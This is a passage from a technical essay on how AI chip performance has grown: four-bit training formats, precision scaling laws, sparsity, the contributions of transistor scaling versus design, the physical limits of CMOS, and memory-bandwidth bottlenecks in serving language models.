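- About 16% of the linear layers, which do most of the model's matrix multiplication, stay in BF16. Most of these are at the end of the network. When every linear layer used FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.
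- Before rounding some of the numbers, the software mixes each group of 16 together in a reversible way, so that one extreme value doesn't dominate a block.
- Weights share scales across square blocks, so that they round to the same values when the model makes a prediction and when the software works out how to correct it.
- Gradients, the numbers that tell the software how to adjust each parameter, round up or down at random. A gradient of 2.7 becomes 3 with a probability of 70% and 2 with a probability of 30%, so the errors cancel out on average.

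The software also keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32. So "4-bit training" uses 4-bit numbers for most of the multiplication but longer numbers for much of the rest.

The 12-billion-parameter model's loss stayed within 1% of the loss of an FP8 version for most of training, and the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% at the end. The two versions scored about the same on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the model got 62.58% and the FP8 version got 62.62%. The gap was larger on coding tests, where the model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 version 59.5%, but Nvidia suspects this was due to noise in the tests.

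Nvidia has since used the method for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion, trained on 20 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about a tenth of their parameters for each token. Training Ultra a second time in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia continued training in BF16 for 74 billion tokens from three points in the run and compared the losses. The average gap was below 0.4%. This is weaker evidence than a full comparison, because the BF16 segments started from weights already trained in FP4. The smallest gap, 0.03%, is also weak evidence about FP4, because training was diverging in both formats at that point.

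*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports full comparisons at a smaller scale. Its improved method narrowed the gap by 0.24 percentage points on one model and 0.36 on another. But an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used four bits. The ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first, so short experiments are a poor way to compare them.

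*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended FP4 to attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, and to the optimizer, the software that updates the weights. Nvidia had left both in longer formats. The table lists the main results.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek tests, 2024 | 16 and 230 billion | about 1 trillion | FP8 | BF16 | under 0.25% |
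| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | slightly over 1.5% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | about 2.5% |
| Nvidia's Ultra, 2026 | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | short BF16 segments | under 0.4% |
| Improved method, 2026 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Improved method, 2026 | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 0.81% |
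| FP4 with attention and optimizer, 2026 | 3 billion | 64 billion | FP4 | BF16 | 0.84% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the details of the method. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit numbers on 160 billion tokens, and the gaps ranged from 0.87% to 6.53%.

### Where fewer bits stop paying

Even a 1% gap can take a lot of extra training to close. In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter test, NVFP4 was about one percentage point ahead of MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss.

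That figure allows a rough check on whether FP4 is worth using. On a GB200, if 16% of the work in the linear layers stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the layers overall run 2.7 times as fast as in BF16. Nvidia's FP8 version kept about 5% of the work in BF16, which makes the layers 1.9 times as fast. FP4 is therefore about 1.4 times as fast as FP8 on a GB200, compared with twice as fast in the chip's specifications. On a GB300 it is about 1.75 times as fast, compared with three times in the specifications. If making up each percentage point of loss takes 36% more tokens, making up a gap of 1.5% takes over 50% more. That would cancel the gain on the GB200 and most of it on the GB300. Making up a gap of 0.4% would take only about 13% more tokens, and FP4 would be clearly worthwhile.

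The exchange rate comes from a single model and would differ for others. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training removes much of the gap. Still, by this calculation, four-bit training is worthwhile only if the gap stays well below 1%.

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs, give a more general answer. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and found that using fewer bits acts like removing parameters:

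N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits, γ is a fitted constant, and N_eff is the effective number of parameters, meaning the size of a full-precision model that would do equally well. The formula has a cube because the weights, the intermediate results and the KV cache each lose accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 8 hardly changes N_eff, but below 8 bits it falls increasingly fast, while the compute per operation falls only in proportion to P. The best precision was 7 to 8 bits, whatever the amount of compute. Below four bits, a model would have to be more than four times larger to reach the same loss, which cancels the benefit of using a quarter as many bits as BF16.

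This result probably understates how well four-bit training can work. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to integer formats, without the techniques that Nvidia later combined, and their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from Tencent and several universities, used floating-point formats in 366 runs and put the best value between 4 and 8 bits for a very wide range of budgets. It also predicted that beyond a certain amount of data, further training makes a low-precision model worse. For a model with a billion parameters, the predicted limit was 27 trillion tokens in FP8 and only 0.4 trillion in FP4. Nvidia's later run doesn't fit this prediction well. Even if the limit grew in proportion to model size, a 12-billion-parameter model would have reached it at about 5 trillion tokens, yet Nvidia's kept improving up to 10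 trillion. Nvidia kept some layers in BF16, which may be part of the reason.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger training budgets favour more bits. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that they do, because some rounding error never goes away. If the ideal value of a weight is 0.25 and the format has only whole numbers, the rounded weight can keep jumping between 0 and 1 however long training lasts. A formula that includes a fixed error of this kind predicted losses better than earlier laws did. As budgets grow and other errors shrink, the fixed error makes up a larger share of the total, and using more bits becomes worth the extra computation.

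Another set of small runs partly supports this. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fitted the losses of models with 10 million to 324 million parameters, and the gap to BF16 shrank as the computing budget grew but didn't disappear. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) concludes, more hopefully, from theory that low precision need not set a lower limit on error if the model and the length of training both grow, although progress is slower. The experiments are too small to settle the matter. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest run Kim and colleagues could have fitted used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than 30,000 times as much.

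### Skipping zeros

Multiplying by zero is wasted work, and many of a trained network's weights are close enough to zero to remove. Zeros in random places are hard for a chip to exploit, because its multipliers work in step and any that skipped a number would have to wait for the others. In 2020 Nvidia addressed this with 2:4 structured sparsity, which requires at least two weights in every group of four neighbouring weights to be zero.

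For example, if a group contains 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0, the chip stores 0.9 and −0.4 with their positions, selects the first and third inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four. This doubles the peak speed. Dally lists Nvidia's H100 at about 2,000 trillion FP8 operations per second without sparsity and 4,000 trillion with it. His chart of a thousandfold gain in ten years uses the higher figure, which includes multiplications that the chip skips.

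The memory saving is less than half because storing the position of each remaining weight takes two bits. A group of four 16-bit weights shrinks from 64 bits to 36, and a group of four 8-bit weights from 32 to 20. Sparsity therefore saves a smaller share of memory as numbers get shorter.

Public figures on how many deployed language models use 2:4 sparsity are hard to find. The available evidence suggests it matters little in training. Nvidia's own method for 4-bit training doesn't include it, and developers who use it must force half the weights to zero in a rigid pattern without harming the model. Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, already skip about nine tenths of their parameters for each token, and they can do this on ordinary chips because the parameters are skipped in whole blocks. The doubling from 2:4 sparsity is best treated as a specification-sheet figure until someone measures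 it in real use.

### How much is left

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calls it implausible that such gains could continue. It also warns that comparing old chips at 16 bits with new ones at 4 gives nearly double the true rate of progress.

Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the speed of machine-learning chips at 16-bit precision doubles about every 2.3 years. If each halving of the bits doubled speed, the last two halvings, from 4 bits to 1, would equal less than five years of progress at that rate. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an FP4 significand has only two bits and the multiplier circuits can't shrink much further. Scale factors also take up a larger share of memory as the numbers get smaller. With NVFP4's block size, they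 add half a bit per number, so moving from 4 bits to 1 would reduce storage from 4.5 bits per number to 1.5, a threefold saving rather than a fourfold one.

Some researchers have gone below four bits. *QuEST* (2025) trained models stably with 1-bit weights and 1-bit intermediate results, but four bits gave the best trade-off between size and loss, slightly ahead of three.

Ternary models, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, need about 1.6 bits per weight. They mainly save memory when the finished model runs. Kumar and colleagues point out that shortening only the weights doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because current GPUs need both inputs to a multiplication in the same format. A chip built for ternary weights could replace multiplication with addition and subtraction, but the intermediate results would still need more bits. Very short weights may still suit systems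 limited by memory. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a scaling law in which each extra bit per weight helps less than the one before, so a fixed amount of memory may be better used for more weights than for longer ones.

Changing how the four bits are used can also reduce error. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* moved one bit from the exponent to the mantissa, which kept models with up to 124 billion parameters closer to BF16 than the usual layout did. Dally favours storing logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With four bits and no sign, the worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for floating point, but adding numbers stored this way is harder. He also lists patterns sparser than 2:4 and skipping zeros in intermediate results as future directions.

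The nearest large gain may come from finishing the move to four bits. If Nvidia could run the last 16% of the linear layers in FP4 too, all the linear layers together would run about 1.5 times as fast as now on a GB200 and 1.8 times as fast on a GB300, nearly as large a gain as halving the bits again would give. But when Agrusa and colleagues ran every layer in FP4, the gap to BF16 kept growing throughout training, even with the best available ways of reducing rounding error.

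## How much smaller transistors contributed and what they can still give

Number formats can be halved in size only about twice more, so further progress may depend more on manufacturing. Nvidia's Bill Dally credits better manufacturing with only a threefold gain out of a 5,000-fold rise in GPU speed over twelve years. The transistor counts of the same chips suggest that manufacturing contributed more, because smaller transistors made room for many more arithmetic circuits. Manufacturing is still improving, but slowly, and much of the latest gain came from using more silicon.

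### Dally's breakdown of a 5,000-fold gain

Nvidia's K20X, a GPU from 2012, had a peak speed of 3.94 trillion operations per second when running neural networks. The B200, announced in 2024, has a peak of 20,000 trillion. In his slides from November 2024, Dally splits the gain into five factors. The last column of the table gives each factor's share on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so a fourfold gain counts twice as much as a twofold one.

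| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chip area | 2× | 8% |
| All five multiplied | 4,800× | 100% |

The product is close to the actual ratio of the two speeds, about 5,080. According to the slides, however, energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold. Four of the factors describe energy savings, and they multiply to 2,400, so together they overstate the savings by about a factor of two. The fifth, chip area, adds speed without saving energy. The part of the speedup that efficiency doesn't explain came from power, which roughly quadrupled.

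Dally gave the same breakdown in a talk at the National University of Singapore, posted in June 2026 as part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. He measured the process gain by performance per watt. Between the 28 nm and 4 nm nodes, the spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, although the node names imply a factor of seven. He said Nvidia was getting less from new manufacturing technology over time and more from chip architecture.

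Dally's earlier version of the breakdown, from August 2023, ended with the H100, the B200's predecessor. It attributed a factor of 16 to formats, 2.5 to process and none to area. The B200 therefore added a factor of 2 from formats, 2 from area and 1.2 from process. Complex instructions, the second-largest source of the whole gain, added nothing. By Dally's 2026 figure, instruction overhead in current GPUs is down to 11%, so there is little left to save.

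### What the extra transistors did

The table shows the number of transistors on Nvidia's main data-centre chips. The first three rows come from NVIDIA (2017) and the others mainly from Tirumala and Wong (2024), two Nvidia engineers. The K40 is closely related to the K20X and has the same number of transistors.

| GPU | Process | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | Millions of transistors per mm² |
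|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 | 28 nm | 7.1 | 551 | 13 |
| P100 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 25 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 4 nm | 80 | 814 | 98 |
| B200 | 4 nm, refined | 208 | over 1,600 | up to 130 |

Transistor density rose about tenfold, far more than Dally's factor of three for process, but the two figures measure different things and can both be right. If wires are nearly three times closer together in both directions, almost nine times as many circuits fit in the same area. However, the energy per operation fell only threefold, so a chip that used all the extra transistors in the old way would have needed more than three times as much power per square millimetre.

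Power per square millimetre rose only about 1.5-fold between the K40 and the B200. Designers could use the extra transistors because shorter numbers and matrix instructions greatly reduced the energy each operation needed. But those savings would have increased the speed of each chip much less without room for more multipliers. The gains depended on one another, so any division of the credit is partly a matter of choice.

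Dally's division is based mainly on energy, and one based on speed gives a different answer. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that halving the number of bits usually doubles peak speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 8 rather than 32. If speed also rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the breakdown looks like this.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
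|---|---|---|
| More transistors per mm² | 10× | 27% |
| Larger chip area | 2.9× | 12% |
| Shorter number formats | 8× | 24% |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 8% |
| Everything else, including matrix instructions and faster clocks | 11× | 28% |

This version probably overstates the contribution of density, since extra transistors help less when power is scarce, and Dally's version probably understates it. The share due to smaller transistors is likely between 13% and 27%.

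Google's first TPU allows a more direct test. It was made at 28 nm like the K20X but multiplied 8-bit numbers in a systolic array, so the difference between the two chips isolates the effect of design and number format. Comparing the TPU with the H100, which also has matrix instructions and 8-bit arithmetic, comes close to isolating the effect of manufacturing. The area and power figures for the K20X are those of the K40.

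| | K20X | First TPU | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | 28 nm | 4 nm |
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 3.9 (32-bit) | 92 (8-bit) | about 2,000 (8-bit) |
| Area (mm²) | 551 | under 331 | 814 |
| Power (W) | 235 | 75 | 700 |
| Peak per mm² | 0.007 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| Peak per watt | 0.017 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The TPU did about 73 times as many operations per watt as the K20X, with no help from smaller transistors. The H100 then did only 2.3 times as many operations per watt as the TPU, but almost nine times as many per square millimetre. These ratios are rough, because the H100 can run many more kinds of program and has much faster memory. They still fit well with the other evidence that design and number formats brought most of the energy savings, while manufacturing mostly made room for more circuits.

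Designers can also use that room to lower power. Nvidia did this with Kepler, the generation that includes the K20X. Its predecessor, Fermi, ran its arithmetic circuits at a double-speed clock, and Kepler replaced each circuit with two running at half the speed. In an example from *Inside Kepler* (Nyland and Jones, 2012), the logic then takes up 1.8 times the area but uses 0.9 times the power, and the clock circuits use half the power. HPCwire (2012) attributed the larger number of cores to the move to 28 nm. The power saving could be credited to chip architecture, but smaller transistors made room for the extra circuits it required.

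### Three estimates of the pace

Published estimates of how fast AI chips improve range from a doubling every 0.8 years to one every 2.3 years. The estimates differ mainly in which one-time gains they include.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. It fits an exponential curve to each measure:

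Y = α × e^(βt)

Y is the quantity measured, such as peak speed, t is the year, and α and β are fitted constants. Annual growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ β. For FP16 speed, β is about 0.48, so speed grows 62% a year and doubles every 1.43 years.

| Measure | All 102 GPUs: growth per year | Doubling time | Fastest GPU of each year: growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
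| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 68.7% | 1.32 years |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years | about 58% | about 1.5 years |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.0 years | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.6% | 8.5 years |

The figure for power in the full set is low partly because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300. Among the fastest models, power rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. The price trend is less certain because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these products, and the researchers had to leave out about a third of the GPUs. All the speeds are theoretical peaks.

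Epoch AI puts the growth in 16-bit speed at only 36% a year, a doubling every 2.3 years. Its estimate covers about 170 devices from many manufacturers, including some devices rarely used for AI, while the MIT researchers looked only at the dominant product line. The two groups also treat tensor cores, Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units, differently. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) counts them as a separate one-time gain of roughly tenfold over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The MIT researchers include them in the trend, reasoning that tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for the same space on the chip.

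They also use FP32 speeds for GPUs made before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware, so their FP16 trend includes the switch from 32 bits to 16. They say that this switch and the first tensor cores together raised speed by about a factor of ten. Growth of 62% a year for 18 years multiplies speed by about 6,100. Without that factor of ten, speed would have grown 610-fold, doubling every 1.9 years. This accounts for more than half of the difference between their estimate and Epoch AI's.

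The highest estimate of growth in AI computing speed is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive. In the version that Nvidia presented in 2024, speed rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from the P100's 19 trillion operations per second to the B200's 20,000 trillion. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and counts operations skipped because they involve zeros. Removing one-time gains such as these lowers the rate a great deal.

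| What the comparison includes | Gain in eight years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as in Huang's law | 1,053× | 0.8 years |
| Without the change from 16 bits to 4 (÷4) | 263× | 1.0 years |
| Also without skipped zeros (÷2) | 132× | 1.1 years |
| Also without the second piece of silicon (÷2) | 66× | 1.3 years |
| Also without the jump to the first tensor cores (÷5.9) | 11× | 2.3 years |

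The last row matches Epoch AI's rate, though the exact match is partly luck. Dividing by 5.9 removes a little too much, because the V100, which introduced tensor cores, was also a larger chip than the P100.

The MIT estimate is the best of the three for judging how much faster the chips used for AI have become. It is less suitable for predicting the next decade, because gains as large as the one from tensor cores would have to keep arriving. A doubling every two years or so is a safer guess for 16-bit speed unless designers find another gain of that size.

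### More silicon per chip

The machine that projects a circuit pattern onto silicon can expose only a little over 800 mm² at a time. Engineers call this the reticle limit. Nvidia's largest chips reached it in 2017 with the V100 and have stayed there since.

The B200 gets around the limit by joining two dies, or pieces of silicon, each about as large as the limit allows. According to Nvidia, the link between them carries 10 terabytes per second, and the pair works as a single GPU. Nvidia had put two dies on one board before, in the K80 of 2014, but those communicated through a much slower switch on the board. Tirumala and Wong explain that Nvidia still makes each die as big as it can because communication within a die is faster and takes less energy than communication between dies.

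Big dies are also more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. Nvidia partly compensates with spare circuits. The full H100 die has 18,432 FP32 cores, but the products sold have 16,896 or 14,592, so a die with a few faulty cores is still usable. Splitting a design into smaller dies would waste even less silicon, but the B200 benefits little from this because its dies are no smaller than earlier ones.

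Joining dies increases the number of transistors in a product without making any of them better, and each added die needs its own silicon and power. According to Epoch AI's data, the H100 peaks at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the B200 at 2,200 trillion. The B200 is 2.2 times as fast with twice as many dies, a gain of about 11% per die. Power rose from 700 watts to 1,000, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, so speed per watt improved about 1.6-fold.

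The gain per die was small partly because the B200's process was only slightly different from the H100's. The Next Platform reports that Nvidia couldn't use TSMC's 3 nm process for this generation and instead used a refined version of the H100's 4 nm process. Nvidia could still move to newer nodes, so some of the benefit of smaller transistors was only delayed.

### What the newest nodes offer

Each new node now brings only a modest benefit. TSMC, which makes these chips for Nvidia, says its 2 nm process uses 25–30% less power than its main 3 nm process at the same speed, and fits about 15% more transistors into a typical chip. Under Dennard scaling, each node halved the power and doubled the density. With a 15% gain in density, the cost per transistor falls only if the cost of a square millimetre of processed silicon rises by less than 15%.

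On-chip memory is a particular problem because SRAM, the type used for caches and similar memories, has nearly stopped shrinking. TSMC's main 3 nm process has the same SRAM cell size as its 5 nm process, 0.021 square micrometres, and 2 nm improves on it only modestly. Accelerators need a lot of this memory. In Google's floor plan of the first TPU, the memory that holds data takes up 37% of the die. If a new process halved the area of everything else on such a chip but left that memory unchanged, the chip would shrink by about 32% instead of 50%.

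The longer-term outlook for shrinking is also poor. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 nm at the 3 nm node to only 38 nm by 2037. If circuits shrank by that ratio in both directions, density would rise 1.6-fold, which would take about 16 months at the usual pace of Moore's law. Manufacturers can raise density further by packing circuits more cleverly or stacking transistors, and the B200 is up to 1.3 times as dense as the H100 on nearly the same process. But these methods don't automatically reduce the energy per operation, and stacking makes heat harder to remove.

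### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, then at Princeton University, argued in 2019 that specialised chips could not sustain progress indefinitely if transistors improve slowly. Specialising a chip means finding a better way to use a given number of transistors for a particular task. There are only so many good ways to do that, and designers find the best ones first. After that, a chip needs more or better transistors to improve much further. Fuchs and Wentzlaff called this limit the accelerator wall.

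Researchers estimated how much specialisation had improved a series of chips by comparing the chips' total improvement with the improvement expected from their transistors alone. A simpler version of this test, using only peak speed and the number of transistors, works for Nvidia's GPUs.

| Period | Rise in peak speed | Rise in number of transistors | Rise in speed per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
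| K20X to V100, 2012–2017, from 32 bits to 16 | 32× | 3.0× | 11× |
| V100 to B200, 2017–2024, at 16 bits | 18× | 9.9× | 1.8× |
| V100 to B200, with 4-bit numbers and skipped zeros | 160× | 9.9× | 16× |

Most of the gain in the first period came from using transistors better, while most of the gain in the second, with the number format held constant, came from having more of them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted this pattern. The table also shows that Nvidia achieved further gains by going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers and by counting skipped zeros. The reduction in bits can't continue for long.

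Google's engineers object that TPUs kept improving well after 2019. Manufacturing also kept improving, so their objection is compatible with the argument. A stronger counterexample would be a large gain in speed per transistor, and per watt, on the same manufacturing process and with the same number format.

Dally expects further gains without much help from manufacturing. In his 2024 slides, he forecast another tenfold improvement in efficiency from better number formats, better use of zeros and less data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold from more efficient and specialised models. In the Singapore talk, he said the easy steps had been taken but there was room for "a bunch of doublings". If he is right about the tenfold gain, the limit is still some way off, although most of his proposals reduce the work to be done rather than make the transistors do it more efficiently.

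### How far CMOS can go

Almost all digital chips use CMOS, the standard way of building logic from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated the most arithmetic such a chip could ever do with one joule of energy. Their formula adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

E is the energy of one operation, N is the number of transistors that switch during it, and Q is the heat from one switch. Each switch also charges one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L is the average length of wire charged, and V is the supply voltage. Q has a physical minimum because erasing a bit must release some heat, and a reliable switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that minimum.

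The second term matters more now. Shrinking a transistor reduces its capacitance, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007. Sending a signal along a wire therefore takes less energy only if the wire gets shorter or the voltage falls.

| Quantity | Current chips | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per centimetre of wire | 2 picofarads | 0.2–2 picofarads |
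| Wire charged per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1–0.6 volts |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | not estimated directly | 30–3,000 |

Drawing values at random from these ranges gives a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could still improve about 200-fold. This estimate is very uncertain, and one standard deviation in either direction gives a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

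Since the comparison is at 16 bits, the 200-fold figure excludes any benefit from shorter numbers. The B200 has already achieved a 1.6-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 130. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubled every three years. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate in the mid-2040s.

They probably couldn't keep up that rate. At the middle of the assumed ranges, supply voltage would be about 0.24 volts, and wires would be a fifth as long with a third of the capacitance per centimetre, which would cut the wire energy of each switch about 130-fold. At the cautious end, which follows the industry roadmap, voltage falls to 0.6 volts, wires shorten to 190 nm and capacitance doesn't change, so the energy falls only 1.7-fold. Designers would then have to get the rest of the improvement by switching fewer transistors per operation, which gets harder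 with time if the accelerator-wall argument is right.

Voltage is the biggest obstacle, as it has been since Dennard scaling broke down. New transistor shapes have greatly reduced leakage. In a FinFET, which manufacturers adopted in the 2010s, the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and controls the current better. By the study's estimates, leakage in a chip with 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts with older transistors and about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs. But transistors also need enough voltage to switch quickly, and one analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would be a one-time gain that halves the energy.

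Electricity still costs much less than the chips themselves. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at American industrial prices. The limit on efficiency would matter more if chips became much cheaper, or if data centres could not get enough power at any price.

### Analogue and optical chips

The CMOS limit doesn't apply to chips that compute in other ways, and some of these suit neural networks well. An analogue chip can store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When it applies an input as a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The chip thus multiplies and adds without moving the weights out of memory. Optical chips do similar arithmetic by changing the strength of light beams and adding them up at a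 detector.

Both kinds have to convert numbers between digital and analogue form, which takes energy, and noise limits their accuracy. IBM researchers reported in 2023 that they had run a speech-recognition network on analogue chips. In 2025 they retrained language models with up to a few billion parameters to tolerate analogue noise, but tested them only in simulation.

Optical hardware has run a small language model. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported that its optical processor ran BERT, a Google model from 2018, with nearly the accuracy of a digital chip. The processor did 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. That is a little over half of the H100's peak efficiency at 16 bits, so the experiment showed that the method works but not that it saves energy. Dally considers non-silicon computing not yet competitive, according to the summary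 published with his Singapore talk. His employer, Nvidia, has an interest in that conclusion, but to refute it a rival would need to run a large language model on less energy than a current GPU uses.

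## Why memory and the links between chips now limit language models

The speed at which a language model generates text is usually limited more by moving data than by arithmetic. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and for a single user this takes hundreds of times longer than the multiplications. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic for many years. Large models run on many chips, which have to wait for one another's results. Adding multipliers to a chip does little to reduce either delay.

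### The roofline formula

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline formula uses it to give the highest speed a program can reach on a particular chip:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The speeds are in FLOP/s and the bandwidth in bytes per second. The two terms are equal at the chip's balance point, which is its peak speed divided by its bandwidth. Below the balance point, the multipliers wait for data, so only faster memory helps, while above it only faster arithmetic helps.

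Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running finished models, has a peak of 10.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP4 and a memory bandwidth of 8,601 GB/s (Gupta and Mugazambi, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, 2026). Its balance point is therefore about 1,170 FLOP per byte.

A dense model uses every parameter for every token. If the chip runs one with 70 billion 4-bit parameters, the weights take up 35 GB, leaving out scale factors. For each token, the chip reads all 35 GB and does about 140 billion FLOP, an intensity of only 4 FLOP per byte. It can read the weights about 246 times a second (8,601 ÷ 35), so a single user gets at most 246 tokens per second. That uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic.

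In prefill, by contrast, the chip can use each weight for every token of the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 4,000 FLOP per byte of weights, which is well above the balance point.

### Why serving more users only partly helps

If the chip serves 294 users each time it reads the weights, the intensity reaches the balance point, and the chip produces about 72,000 tokens per second in total. Each user still gets 246 tokens per second, so by this calculation serving the other 293 takes almost no extra time.

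This result no longer holds once the KV cache is counted, because the chip has to reread a separate cache for each user. Suppose the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per token in each layer, a common arrangement at this size. A conversation of 8,000 tokens then needs a cache of 1.3 GB. The TPU 8i has 288 GB of memory, of which 253 GB is left after the weights, enough for 193 such caches. In the table, one step produces one token for every user.

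| Users | Length of each conversation | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cache ignored | 35 GB | 246 | 246 | 0.3% |
| 294 | cache ignored | 35 GB | 246 | 72,000 | 100% |
| 193 | 8,000 tokens | 288 GB | 30 | 5,800 | 8% |
| 15 | 100,000 tokens | 281 GB | 31 | 460 | 0.6% |

The last column counts only multiplication by the weights. Including attention would raise the last two figures to about 9% and 2%.

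A chip with more memory but the same bandwidth would do little better. At 8,000 tokens, each extra user makes the chip read another 1.3 GB and do another 140 billion FLOP, or 107 FLOP per byte. Even with unlimited room for caches, computing with the weights could use at most about 9% of the chip's peak speed. The chip could reach the balance point between computing and reading memory only if conversations averaged less than about 700 tokens. These figures fit Together AI's estimate that running models often uses less than a tenth of the chips' computing capacity. Many new model designs try to shrink the KV cache because that reduces how much the chip has to read for each user.

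### How far memory has fallen behind

Among the fastest Nvidia GPUs of each year, FP16 arithmetic speed per unit of memory bandwidth rose 30.2% a year between 2007 and 2025, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* At that rate, the ratio grows about 14-fold in a decade. Memory bandwidth itself grew 29.6% a year, but arithmetic speed grew at more than twice that rate.

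A small part of the trend is harmless because it came from the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. This doubled the speed of arithmetic but also halved the bytes per number, so programs that made the switch were no more limited by bandwidth than before. Epoch AI, which left out the jump to tensor cores, measured a slower divergence in 2023. It found that computation doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years, which implies that the ratio of computation to bandwidth grows about 14% a year.

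Google's TPUs show the same trend. From the second generation to the seventh, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,300 trillion FLOP/s, while memory bandwidth rose 12-fold, from 600 to 7,370 GB/s. The balance point therefore rose from 77 to 312 FLOP per byte, although it fell from 224 to 166 between TPU v4 and v5p because Google more than doubled the bandwidth. The gap is partly a matter of cost, since designers can buy more bandwidth.

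### Why faster memory is expensive

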